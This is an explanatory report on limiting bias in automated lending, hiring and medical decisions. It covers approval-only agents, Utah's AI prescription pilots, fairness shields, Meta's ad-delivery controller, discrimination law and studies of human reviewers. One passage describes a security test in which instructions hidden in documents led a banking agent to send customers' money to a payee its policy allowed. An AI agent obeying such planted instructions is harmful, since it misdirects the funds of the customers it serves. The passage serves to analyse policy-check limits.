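The lender could let its agent approve loans but take away the tool that refuses them. Everyone the agent would have refused then goes to a loan officer. In the example, that means 1,320 of group B's 4,000 applications, including the 120 that the bias affected. If the officer judges those 120 correctly, the applicants face a delay instead of losing a loan. The example doesn't show how often human reviewers correct a biased recommendation rather than repeat it.

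The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) prohibits a health insurer's software from refusing, postponing or changing a patient's care based even partly on a judgement about medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that judgement after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*.

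The ban covers delays as well as refusals, so an insurer can't get around it by leaving requests in a queue. An insurer that refuses a request has to explain its clinical reasons and give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The law also prohibits using the software in a way that discriminates, directly or indirectly, in violation of state or federal law.

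The ban applies only to decisions about medical necessity, so it doesn't cover refusals on purely contractual grounds, such as when the policy excludes a treatment for everyone. The wording also leaves unclear how far software may approve treatment by itself. Approval isn't on the list of forbidden actions, but the sentence after that list reserves every determination of medical necessity for a professional.

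Letting an agent approve applicants but not reject them works well when approving one person doesn't reduce another's chance. A lender can approve every qualified applicant, but an employer with ten interview places can't invite everyone. If its agent fills all ten, it has in effect rejected everyone else. To make the limit meaningful, the employer has to keep some places for a recruiter to fill or treat the agent's invitations as drafts.

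Some disparity remains even in lending. If the agent immediately approves 70% of group A and 67% of group B, a larger share of group B has to wait, and a buyer who waits a week for a mortgage may lose the house.

### Delays, caps and referrals

Delaying a decision leaves time to reverse it. The lender could hold each refusal for a week before sending it and check for bias weekly. If a check finds the bias, the lender can correct that week's 28 wrongful refusals before the applicants hear about them. A week's delay is of little use if the checks are much less frequent. With a quarterly check, only the last 28 of the 360 wrongful refusals would still be on hold, and the lender would already have sent the other 332.

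What happens during the delay also matters. Under California's law, an insurer that decides to stop paying for treatment already under way can't end it until the patient's provider knows of the decision and has agreed on a suitable care plan. The patient keeps the treatment until then. Patients have to wait for new treatment, so the law sets deadlines of five business days in ordinary cases and 72 hours in urgent ones, counted from when the insurer has the information it needs.

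A cap on volume limits the harm by number of decisions instead of by time. In the lending example, bias causes 120 of the 1,320 refusals in group B, or about one in eleven. If the agent has to stop after 200 of these refusals until someone reviews a sample, the bias harms about 18 people before the review. If applications tripled, the harm between weekly checks would grow from 28 people to about 83, but the harm under the cap would stay at about 18. A cap on approvals is riskier because applicants who come after the agent reaches it have to wait, and members of one group may tend to apply later than others.

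An organisation can also refer certain cases to a person. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of payments above a set amount. It also recommends recording why a person approved or rejected an action. To reduce harm from bias, the most useful cases to refer are those near the cutoff, where even a small bias can change the result.

Suppose the lender approves scores of 70 or more, and an applicant's name never moves a score by more than 2 points. If an application passes under one name and fails under another, both scores must lie between 68 and 72. Referring everyone in that range catches every decision that the name could reverse. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, that range would contain about 4% of applications, or 160 of group B's 4,000.

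The guarantee depends on the largest effect a name has on any file's score, which may be well above the average. A band of 2 points would also miss many decisions that change by chance, since chance moved scores far more than names did in Morla and colleagues' hiring tests. The lender would need to test many matched files and choose a wider band, which would give its staff more work.

### Utah's prescription pilots

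Utah is trying several of these limits together in medicine. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported for Becker's Hospital Review that the state had approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions under physician oversight. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The system can only choose from preapproved topical treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026).

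Physicians supervise the system in three stages, and the number of patients determines how closely they do so. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of these stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
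| 3 | Later patients | One physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

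These targets could hide a bias against a small group. Suppose 10 of the first 100 patients have dark skin, and the physicians disagree with 5 of those 10 prescriptions but with none of the other 90. Overall agreement is 95%, which meets the target, although the system is wrong for half of the patients with dark skin. The absence of serious adverse events is also weak evidence of safety for a group this small. Even if a treatment seriously harmed a quarter of such patients, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no harm among ten. The state could ask for agreement rates by skin tone, but it would need more than 100 patients to measure them well.

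The reviews may also miss people who should have received a prescription but didn't. In the first and third stages, the reviews the company describes mainly cover prescriptions that the system wrote. Patients whom the system refers to a doctor can still get treatment, and any patient can message a physician through the app. But if some groups get immediate treatment less often than others, a sample of prescriptions might not show it.

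The state also limits the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months, covers only the services in the company's proposal, and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. In an earlier pilot, however, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, disclaimed liability in its terms of service, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The same article found no plans for an independent evaluation of that pilot.

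Doctronic's pilot used a similar staged design. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and that about 10% are sampled after that. Counting by class is useful because a long run of safe blood-pressure renewals doesn't give the system more freedom with another type of medicine. Utah's medical licensing board still urged the state in April 2026 to suspend the pilot, but the state's AI office declined, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

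In a third pilot, run by Legion Health, the triggers for a referral include suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects, pregnancy and any request for a human review, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The right to request a review helps with bias in a way the other triggers don't, because a patient can use it without knowing what went wrong, but it helps only people who think to ask.

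### Bias within the permitted actions

An agent can follow every rule and still favour one group. Suppose an employer's agent may invite up to 100 applicants, all of whom must meet a minimum standard, and may not reject anyone without approval. Two groups each have 300 equally qualified applicants who meet the standard. The agent invites 60 from group A and 40 from group B. The policy check correctly allows all 100 invitations, but group B's selection rate is only 0.67 times group A's, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

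The check also doesn't cover the 260 people in group B who weren't invited, because it runs only when the agent proposes an action. The employer can partly fix this by requiring the agent to record a decision on every applicant by a deadline and sending any applicants without one to a recruiter. That prevents the agent from ignoring people, but a biased decision may still look reasonable on its own.

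Security tests have shown that an agent can do harm without breaking its rules. In Yu and colleagues' banking simulation, attackers hid instructions in documents to make the agent send them money. A policy check blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed. Palumbo and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. A biased choice between two acceptable candidates is usually such an action, since no rule forbids inviting either of them.

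The employer could remove the agent's remaining choice by drawing lots among the 600 people who meet the standard. Each group would then get 50 invitations on average, whatever the agent preferred. But the employer would lose any information the agent's ranking contained about who was better at the job. To keep the ranking, it has to compare the total invitations for the two groups, which no check on a single action can do.

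## Can a controller correct group disparities as decisions are made?

In the last example, the agent's hundred invitations broke no rule, and group B's worse results were visible only in the totals. A controller can track those totals while the agent works and change some decisions before they take effect. It needs each person's group, the agent's recommendation and the largest disparity the employer will accept, but no information about how the model works.

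### Adjusting outputs after training

The idea predates language-model agents. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro showed how to correct a finished predictor without retraining it. Their method uses past cases with known outcomes to choose a separate cutoff for each group, so that qualified people in both groups have the same chance of a favourable decision. If no cutoff gives exactly the right rate, the method accepts some people at random, as the controller in the skills-test example did with people who had failed the test. The adjustment equalises the rates on average, but they can still differ within any particular hundred decisions.

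*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a related method that LinkedIn used to rank the candidates recruiters see. Each group has a target share, such as its share of the candidates who qualify for the search. The software fills the list from the top. Among the first k places, a group with target share p must have between p × k rounded down and p × k rounded up. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, its highest-scoring remaining candidate comes next. Otherwise, the next place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

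Suppose 60% of the qualified candidates are women. The top three men score 95, 92 and 90, and the top three women score 80, 78 and 70. Ranking by score alone would put three men and two women in the first five places. The method instead ranks them 95 (man), 80 (woman), 92 (man), 78 (woman), 70 (woman), and the man with 90 points drops from third place to sixth.

With three or more groups, two groups can be due the same place in this simple version. Other versions give each place to the group that would otherwise fall short soonest. Suppose the targets are 55%, 30% and 15%, and the first nine places hold five, three and one candidates from the three groups. Without another candidate, the first group would fall short at place 11 and the third at place 14, so the tenth place goes to the first group.

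In a live test, the share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%, and LinkedIn's business metrics showed no statistically significant change. LinkedIn then moved to deploy the method to all users of its Recruiter product. The method builds representative lists by design, so the 95% mainly confirms that the software works. The stable business metrics are more informative because they suggest that recruiters found the new lists about as useful. But these results date from 2019, six years before LinkedIn launched Hiring Assistant globally, so they aren't evidence about how that agent ranks people.

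### Meta's system for housing advertisements

Meta built its controller to settle a lawsuit. In June 2022 the US government alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics when choosing which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. Meta agreed to develop the Variance Reduction System and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

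*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains the special meaning of "variance" here. Suppose men and women each account for half of all the advertising that an ad's eligible audience has recently seen, but 40% of this ad's showings go to men and 60% to women. The variance is half the sum of the two differences, ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men to match the even split. The system responds by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for particular users, which changes how often the ad wins the auction for space on their screens.

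Users report their own sex, but Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The component that adjusts bids receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but no label for the user's race or sex.

The settlement requires 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 showings to have a variance of no more than 0.1 for sex, and 81.0% to meet the same limit for estimated race. Guidehouse, a firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checks Meta's compliance. It had issued five reports by the end of 2024. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies and can't examine the underlying data.

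A company could meet these targets without helping many people, because an ad with 1,000 showings counts as much as one with a million. Suppose there are 920 small ads with 1,000 showings each and 80 large ones with a million each. Correcting only the small ads would cover 92% of ads but about 1% of showings. The targets also count showings, not people, so a company can balance the figures by showing an ad repeatedly to the same women, or by showing it to fewer men, which gives no woman a new opportunity.

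To measure the system's effect, Imana and colleagues ran pairs of campaigns with the same real ad, one with the correction and one without. The correction reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. An alternative the researchers call budget splitting reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less than Meta's system, so the higher cost came from Meta's design rather than from the goal of reducing disparities.

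Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department, so the settlement as agreed doesn't guarantee that Meta will use the system after that date.

### How a fairness shield works

LinkedIn's method needs the whole list of candidates before it starts, and Meta's system only pushes the averages in the right direction. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) proposed a controller that handles people one at a time and still guarantees that the final totals meet a fairness limit.

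A fairness shield monitors a series of yes-or-no decisions about people from two groups. For each decision, it receives the person's group, the recommendation and the penalty for overriding that recommendation, but not the application itself. The penalty can be the same for everyone, which discourages overrides in general, or it can reflect the classifier's confidence, so that changing a borderline decision carries a smaller penalty than changing a clear one.

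The employer sets a limit on the gap between the groups and chooses a horizon, the number of decisions after which the gap must be within that limit. The gap may exceed the limit before the horizon, but the shield must bring it within the limit by then for every possible sequence of applicants. Among the policies that achieve this, the shield uses the one with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose ten people apply, five from each group, and the groups' acceptance rates may differ by at most 0.2. The agent recommends accepting four people from group A and two from group B, so the rates are 80% and 40%, a gap of 0.4. One override can reduce the gap to 0.2, either by rejecting one of the four from group A, which gives rates of 60% and 40%, or by accepting one more person from group B, which gives 80% and 60%.

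Choosing the cheapest override would be easy with all ten recommendations available, but the shield must decide on each applicant before it sees the next. It therefore works out its policy backwards from the end. Let h be the history of decisions so far and v(h) the lowest expected cost of finishing within the limit. After the last decision,

v(h) = 0 if the gap is within the limit, and ∞ otherwise

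Before that,

v(h) = Σ θ(x) × min[v(h, keep), v(h, override) + c]

Here x is the next applicant's combination of group, recommendation and override cost c, and θ(x) is the probability of that combination. The sum runs over every combination. For each one, the shield compares the cost of keeping the recommendation with the cost of overriding it, including the expected later costs of each choice. The value is infinite for any history after which the limit can no longer be met.

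Suppose the shield has made eight of the ten decisions, accepting three of four people from group A and two of four from group B. The ninth applicant is from group A, and the agent recommends acceptance. The tenth will be from group B. The agent recommends rejecting 60% of applicants from group B, and overriding the tenth recommendation would carry a penalty of 1.

| Decision on the ninth applicant | Accepted from group A | Allowed decisions on the tenth | Expected later cost |
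|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, as recommended | 4 of 5 | Only acceptance | 0.6 |
| Reject | 3 of 5 | Either | 0 |

The shield rejects the ninth applicant if the penalty for that override is less than 0.6. It would accept a strong candidate whose rejection carries a penalty of 0.9 and reject a borderline one whose rejection carries a penalty of 0.3. The borderline candidate might lose the place unnecessarily, because the agent could have recommended accepting the tenth applicant anyway. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025), works through a similar choice near the end of a sequence of 50 candidates.

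The final gap depends only on how many people from each group have applied and how many the shield has accepted, so v can be calculated for each combination of these four counts instead of for every possible history. For 100 applicants, there are about 4.6 million combinations, and the calculation took Cano and colleagues about a second. There could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ histories, because even with a constant override cost, each applicant multiplies the number by eight (two groups, two recommendations and two final decisions). If the probabilities θ are wrong, the shield's overrides may cost more than necessary, but it still meets the limit.

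### What the guarantee requires

When one group is rare, limiting the gap in acceptance rates for every possible sequence of applicants can force the shield to disregard how good the candidates are. Suppose the first nine of ten applicants are from group A. If the tenth is from group B, that group's acceptance rate will be either 0% or 100%. To keep the gap within 20 percentage points, the shield must already have accepted at most one or at least eight of the nine applicants from group A. Cano and colleagues note that such skewed sequences are unlikely in most settings.

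The shield also doesn't control how many people it accepts. In the example of ten applicants, the agent recommended six acceptances, and one override changes that to five or seven. An employer with exactly six interview places would need two overrides, one in each group, to bring both groups to three. For a fixed number of places, a method that re-ranks the whole list is a better fit.

A limit on the difference between groups' selection rates can also permit a large relative disparity. For example, a limit of 0.1 allows rates of 20% and 10%, which is a ratio of 0.5. The fixed-horizon method can limit the ratio instead, but the guarantees for the repeated versions cover only differences.

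### What the tests found

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard datasets covering income, reoffending, credit risk and bank marketing. They trained small neural networks in five ways, four of them intended to reduce bias, and set limits from 0.05 to 0.2. Each run had 100 decisions for demographic parity or 75 for equal opportunity. The classifiers never exceeded the limit with a shield, but without one they exceeded it in 44% of cases for demographic parity (the paper's appendix gives 42.5%) and 65% for equal opportunity.

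Some of the unshielded violations were probably due to chance. If a classifier has a 30% chance of accepting each applicant, and 50 people from each group apply, the gap in acceptance rates will exceed 0.05 in about 59% of runs, but will exceed 0.2 in only about 2%. So when the limit is tight, many overrides correct chance differences rather than bias.

Since the mathematics guarantees that the shields meet the limit, the main question is how much accuracy they lose. The table shows the accuracy losses, with the limit set at 0.1, for the classifiers that the researchers trained without any measure against bias. The losses are relative to the accuracy without a shield, so a 10% loss reduces an accuracy of 80% to 72%. The fifth column shows each classifier's test accuracy after the loss.

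| Dataset and groups | Accuracy without a shield | Loss, demographic parity | Loss, equal opportunity | Accuracy left, equal opportunity | Accuracy of rejecting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 85.2% | 1.9% | 11.7% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Income, race | 85.2% | 1.2% | 11.6% | 75.3% | 75.1% |
| Bank marketing, age | 91.3% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| Reoffending, sex | 65.3% | 1.8% | 18.4% | 53.3% | 54.5% |
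| Reoffending, race | 64.8% | 1.0% | 18.9% | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Credit risk, age | 74.7% | 3.5% | 58.7% | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| Credit risk, sex | 75.5% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 34.4% | 30.0% |

Cano and colleagues describe the loss as small in most cases, which is true for demographic parity but not for equal opportunity. The exception under demographic parity is the bank data, where the smaller age group makes up only 2.6% of people. Under equal opportunity, the last two columns are so close that the shield probably met the limit by rejecting nearly everyone, which requires no model but does give qualified people in both groups the same chance.

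Looser limits reduce the loss, but at 0.2 the loss for equal opportunity in the credit data is still 36% for age and 25% for sex, which is far too much for a lender. The median loss was also smaller for classifiers trained to be fair, because the shield had less to correct. This is another reason to start with the least biased model available.

### Shields for decisions that never stop

Most employers and lenders keep receiving applications indefinitely. Restarting the shield every 100 decisions can still leave a large gap in acceptance rates over time, even when there is no gap within each period. Suppose 1 person from group A and 99 from group B apply in the first period, and the shield accepts none of them. In the second period, 99 people from group A and 1 from group B apply, and the shield accepts them all. The gap is zero in each period, but over both periods the shield has accepted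 99 of 100 people from group A and 1 of 100 from group B.

Cano and colleagues tested three ways to keep the running total within the limit, using ten periods of 50 decisions each. Static-Fair reuses the same shield in every period. Static-BW keeps each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band in every period. Dynamic computes a new shield for each period that takes all earlier decisions into account. Each method guarantees fairness only under an assumption about how many people from each group apply.

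| Method | Limit on | Runs that satisfied the assumption | Runs within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | Demographic parity | 0% | 95.7% |
| Static-Fair | Equal opportunity | 0% | 100% |
| Static-BW | Demographic parity | 43.8% | 83.1% |
| Static-BW | Equal opportunity | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Dynamic | Demographic parity | 100% | 100% |
| Dynamic | Equal opportunity | 49.8% | 100% |

The assumptions tend to fail when one group is small. With a band 0.1 wide, Static-BW needs at least ten applicants from each group in every period. If a group makes up 10% of applicants and each period has 50 people, only about one period in forty will include at least ten from that group. The Dynamic method can have a similar problem. If a group has had two applicants and one was accepted, a third applicant moves its rate to either 33% or 67%, and no rate for the other group is within 0.1 of both.

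Cano Córdoba explains that when the assumption fails beyond recovery, the Static-BW and Dynamic shields stop intervening until the next period. A small minority is therefore most likely to lose the guarantee. Static-Fair keeps working then, but with no guarantee for the running total.

The Dynamic method is the best of the three on this evidence. With a limit of 0.1 on demographic parity, it reduced accuracy by 0.5% to 2.1%, compared with 6.0% to 11.9% for Static-BW. It needs more computing time because it calculates a new shield for every period, but a delay of a second matters little to a lender that takes days to decide on a loan.

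### Energy shields

A conventional shield does nothing for long stretches and then forces a series of decisions when the disparity between groups nears the limit. The shield in *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) instead overrides decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the disparity grows. The paper also sets two separate targets for the disparity, a wide range it should stay within after an initial period and a narrower range it should approach in the long run.

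Their simplest example has two advertisers competing for one space. Suppose a system picks advertiser A 65% of the time, and the target is 50%. While A's share is too high, the shield accepts every choice of B and reverses a choice of A with a probability that rises with A's share. The share settles where the two forces balance. For it to settle at 50%, the probability of a reversal at that point must be

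(0.65 − 0.50)/0.65 ≈ 23%

The shield then reverses about 15% of all choices (0.65 × 0.23), which is the gap between 65% and 50%. A version for two groups of applicants works the same way on the difference between their acceptance rates.

The long-run result is a mathematical guarantee, as long as the system's underlying behaviour doesn't change. The short-run guarantee is much weaker. If a share should settle at 0.5 and stay between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability that it is outside this range after t decisions is at most

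2 × exp(−t × 0.1²/32)

This bound falls below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions, so it would give little reassurance to an employer with 500 applicants a year. The shields did far better in simulations, though, and the researchers can calculate the risk more precisely for early decisions.

The researchers compared energy shields with two of the earlier shields on the income, reoffending and credit data, using runs of 500 decisions. The earlier shields had a limit of 0.15. The energy shields had the same limit in the short run and aimed for 0.075 in the long run.

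| Shield | Average gap after a third of the run | Average gap at the end | Average number of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Static-Fair | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shields ended with the smallest gap but made four times as many overrides as the Dynamic shield. The Dynamic shield only had to keep the gap below 0.15, which it did, so the comparison doesn't show which design would need fewer overrides to reach 0.075. In one of the 18 combinations of data and classifier, the energy shield's average gap at the end was 0.095, above its long-run target.

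Random overrides avoid the abrupt switch near a limit, but they are harder to justify to the people affected. Two applicants from the same group with identical files could apply one after the other and get different answers because of a random number.

### Putting a shield around an agent

All these tests used conventional classifiers on tables of data, not language-model agents. A shield could work with an agent in principle, since it needs only a group, a recommendation and a cost. But the agent might not behave as the calculations assume. The fairness-shield experiments kept the pattern of applicants and recommendations constant. An agent with memory may learn from the shield's overrides and change its later recommendations.

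The position of the shield matters too. In the earlier example with four hiring stages, a shield that equalised just the last stage would raise the final selection ratio from 0.66 to only 0.73, because the first three would already have removed more people from group B.

Equal opportunity is especially hard to enforce in practice because the shield needs data, after each decision, on whether the person was qualified. The datasets included this for everyone, but a real lender or employer rarely finds out whether the people it refuses were qualified.

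The shield also requires data on each person's group, and estimates like Meta's introduce errors. If two groups are equally large and 20% of the labels in each are wrong at random, the measured gap will be only 60% of the real one, so a measured gap of 0.1 means a real gap of about 0.17. The published shields also handle only two groups at a time, but an employer may need to compare several races as well as men and women.

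### Treating similar people differently

A fairness shield narrows the disparity between groups by making some decisions depend on a person's group, which is another kind of bias. In the example with ten applicants, the shield rejects a borderline ninth applicant from group A. It would have accepted the same application if the ninth applicant had been from group B and the tenth from group A.

In US hiring, a controller that corrects group disparities by adjusting scores or cutoffs may be illegal. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The statute doesn't define such a test, so an employer might argue that an agent's assessment of a résumé isn't one. But the general ban on treating applicants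 differently because of race or sex would still apply.

Courts allow some correction, but not much. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. The city would have needed a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. Older decisions allow some voluntary affirmative action plans, but in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that members of a majority group don't need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a claim. An applicant rejected by a shield would have unusually good evidence, because the software's log would record that the agent had recommended acceptance and that the shield had reversed the recommendation because of group totals.

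US employers can record applicants' race and sex for monitoring, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking about either. There are exceptions, such as monitoring home loans. A lender that doesn't have this information would have to estimate each applicant's group before it could use a shield.

EU law allows positive action, but the Court of Justice has objected to automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that gave women absolute priority over equally qualified men in fields where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because an individual assessment could still favour a male candidate. A shield that uses only group totals to override decisions looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*.

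Ethnicity raises a further problem in the EU, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. The GDPR also bars most fully automated decisions that use such data and significantly affect a person, unless that person has given explicit consent or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Data on sex and age doesn't have this special protection.

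The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a narrow exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process specially protected data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception is part of the rules on data for training and testing, so it is doubtful that an employer could rely on it for a controller that uses ethnicity in every live decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems.

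Defenders of group-aware correction can reply that the model's recommendation was not neutral to begin with. If an agent takes four points off every application from group B for no good reason, adding four points back treats people equally. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many ways of considering race to remove a model's bias aren't discrimination, and so need no special justification. When discussing accuracy, Cano Córdoba puts "correct" in quotation marks because the answers in the datasets may themselves be biased. And if the penalty for an override rises with the model's confidence, the controller mainly overrides borderline recommendations, where the model's judgement is least reliable.

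This is a good argument for correcting a known error in the model, but a shield responds to a gap in the same way whether it comes from a biased score, a difference in qualifications or chance. An employer that has the group totals can instead use them as a warning, find the cause and change the process for everyone. For instance, replacing the rule about continuous employment narrowed the gap without using anyone's group to decide their application. This approach takes longer than an automatic override and doesn't guarantee that the gap will stay within a set limit, but it avoids rejecting people because of how many others from their group the employer has already accepted.

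## Do human reviewers stop biased recommendations?

Finding the cause of a disparity takes time, and employers have to keep screening applicants in the meantime. Most employers have a person check the software's recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

How much human review protects applicants depends on how often reviewers disagree with the agent when it is wrong. In the earlier lending example, a loan officer received 1,320 refusals in group B each month, 120 of them caused by bias. If the officer overturns only one in ten of the biased refusals, 108 people still lose a loan each month, and the lender's records now show that a person made the decision.

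Three large studies have measured how people respond to biased recommendations, with very different results.

### Reviewers who copied the AI

Wilson and colleagues recruited 575 people in the US through an online platform and got usable data from 528. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. Other volunteers had rated these four candidates' work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was unqualified and served as an attention check. Names and membership in groups such as a Black Student Union indicated race. All the candidates were men.

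Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers estimated how often white candidates got two of the three places.

Participants did the first task alone and the next three with a simulated AI. When neutral, the AI recommended one white candidate and one from the other group. When moderately biased, it favoured white candidates about as often as three real language models had in a ranking test, or favoured the other group at that same rate. When severely biased, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

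| Recommendation | Well-paid jobs: AI favours white candidates | Well-paid jobs: people do | Low-paid jobs: AI favours white candidates | Low-paid jobs: people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
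| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without an AI, or with a neutral one, people chose about evenly. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices didn't differ significantly from its recommendations. People noticeably resisted only severe bias, and even then they followed the AI's recommendations about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs and 85% for low-paid ones.

The study's design partly explains why participants followed the AI so closely. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so a participant who took the AI's advice gave up nothing and saved time. The bias was also hard to recognise, because each participant saw only one severely biased list, and an AI that picked two of the four at random would choose both white candidates one time in six. The results therefore apply best to close decisions, where a reviewer has no strong view and sees one case at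 a time. A small bias is also most likely to change decisions like these.

Scepticism about the AI only partly protected people from its bias. Among people who said its recommendations weren't important to them, severe bias in the stereotypical direction (white candidates for well-paid jobs, others for low-paid ones) changed choices by only 4% on average, compared with 49% for severe bias in the opposite direction. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people notice the kind of bias they expect. That would be a problem with recent models, several of which slightly favour Black applicants and women.

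Participants also took an implicit-association test, which measures how quickly someone pairs racial groups with signs of high or low status. Some were randomly assigned to take it before the hiring tasks and others afterwards. Taking it first increased the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in well-paid jobs by about 13%. The overall relationship between the order of the tasks and the type of job was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the 13% is a rough estimate. The estimate also combines tasks with and without an AI, so it doesn't show that the test helps people resist a biased recommendation. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices.

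Most participants weren't professional recruiters, although experience of hiring made no significant difference. No real candidate's job depended on their choices.

### Professionals who often disagreed with the AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the team worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

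The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of an investment's return to give back to a lender. The professionals, acting as employers or lenders, then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved or how much that person had repaid.

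The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work alone, with a "fair" AI or with a discriminatory one. Both AIs used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The discriminatory AI also used gender and nationality, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

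The professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant an overall grade two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The fair AI's grades influenced them no more than the discriminatory AI's did.

Even this weak influence reversed the professionals' gender bias. Without an AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men, and its bias towards Germans also affected their choices.

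The discriminatory AI influenced people despite the warning. The warning may have reduced that influence, but the experiment can't show this because everyone who used that AI received a warning.

### Automation bias and selective overriding

Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. They can rely too much on a machine's output, as Wilson and colleagues' participants did, which is called automation bias. They can also override selectively, rejecting recommendations mainly when these conflict with their own preferences, which can bias the final decisions even when the agent is even-handed.

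Suppose an unbiased agent recommends 50 people from each of two equally large groups, A and B. The reviewer approves all 50 from group A but rejects 5 of the 50 from group B. The review lowers the selection ratio from 1 to 0.9.

The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount with the fair AI, the discriminatory AI and no AI. The AI's bias therefore seems to have been added to the reviewer's own. For example, if a reviewer working alone chooses the Italian in 45 of 100 evenly matched pairs of an Italian and a German, an AI that shifts five choices towards Germans would reduce that to 40, while a neutral one would leave it at 45. Gaudeul and colleagues go further than their data support when they conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI to favour applicants they preferred and followed the discriminatory AI more often when it agreed with them.

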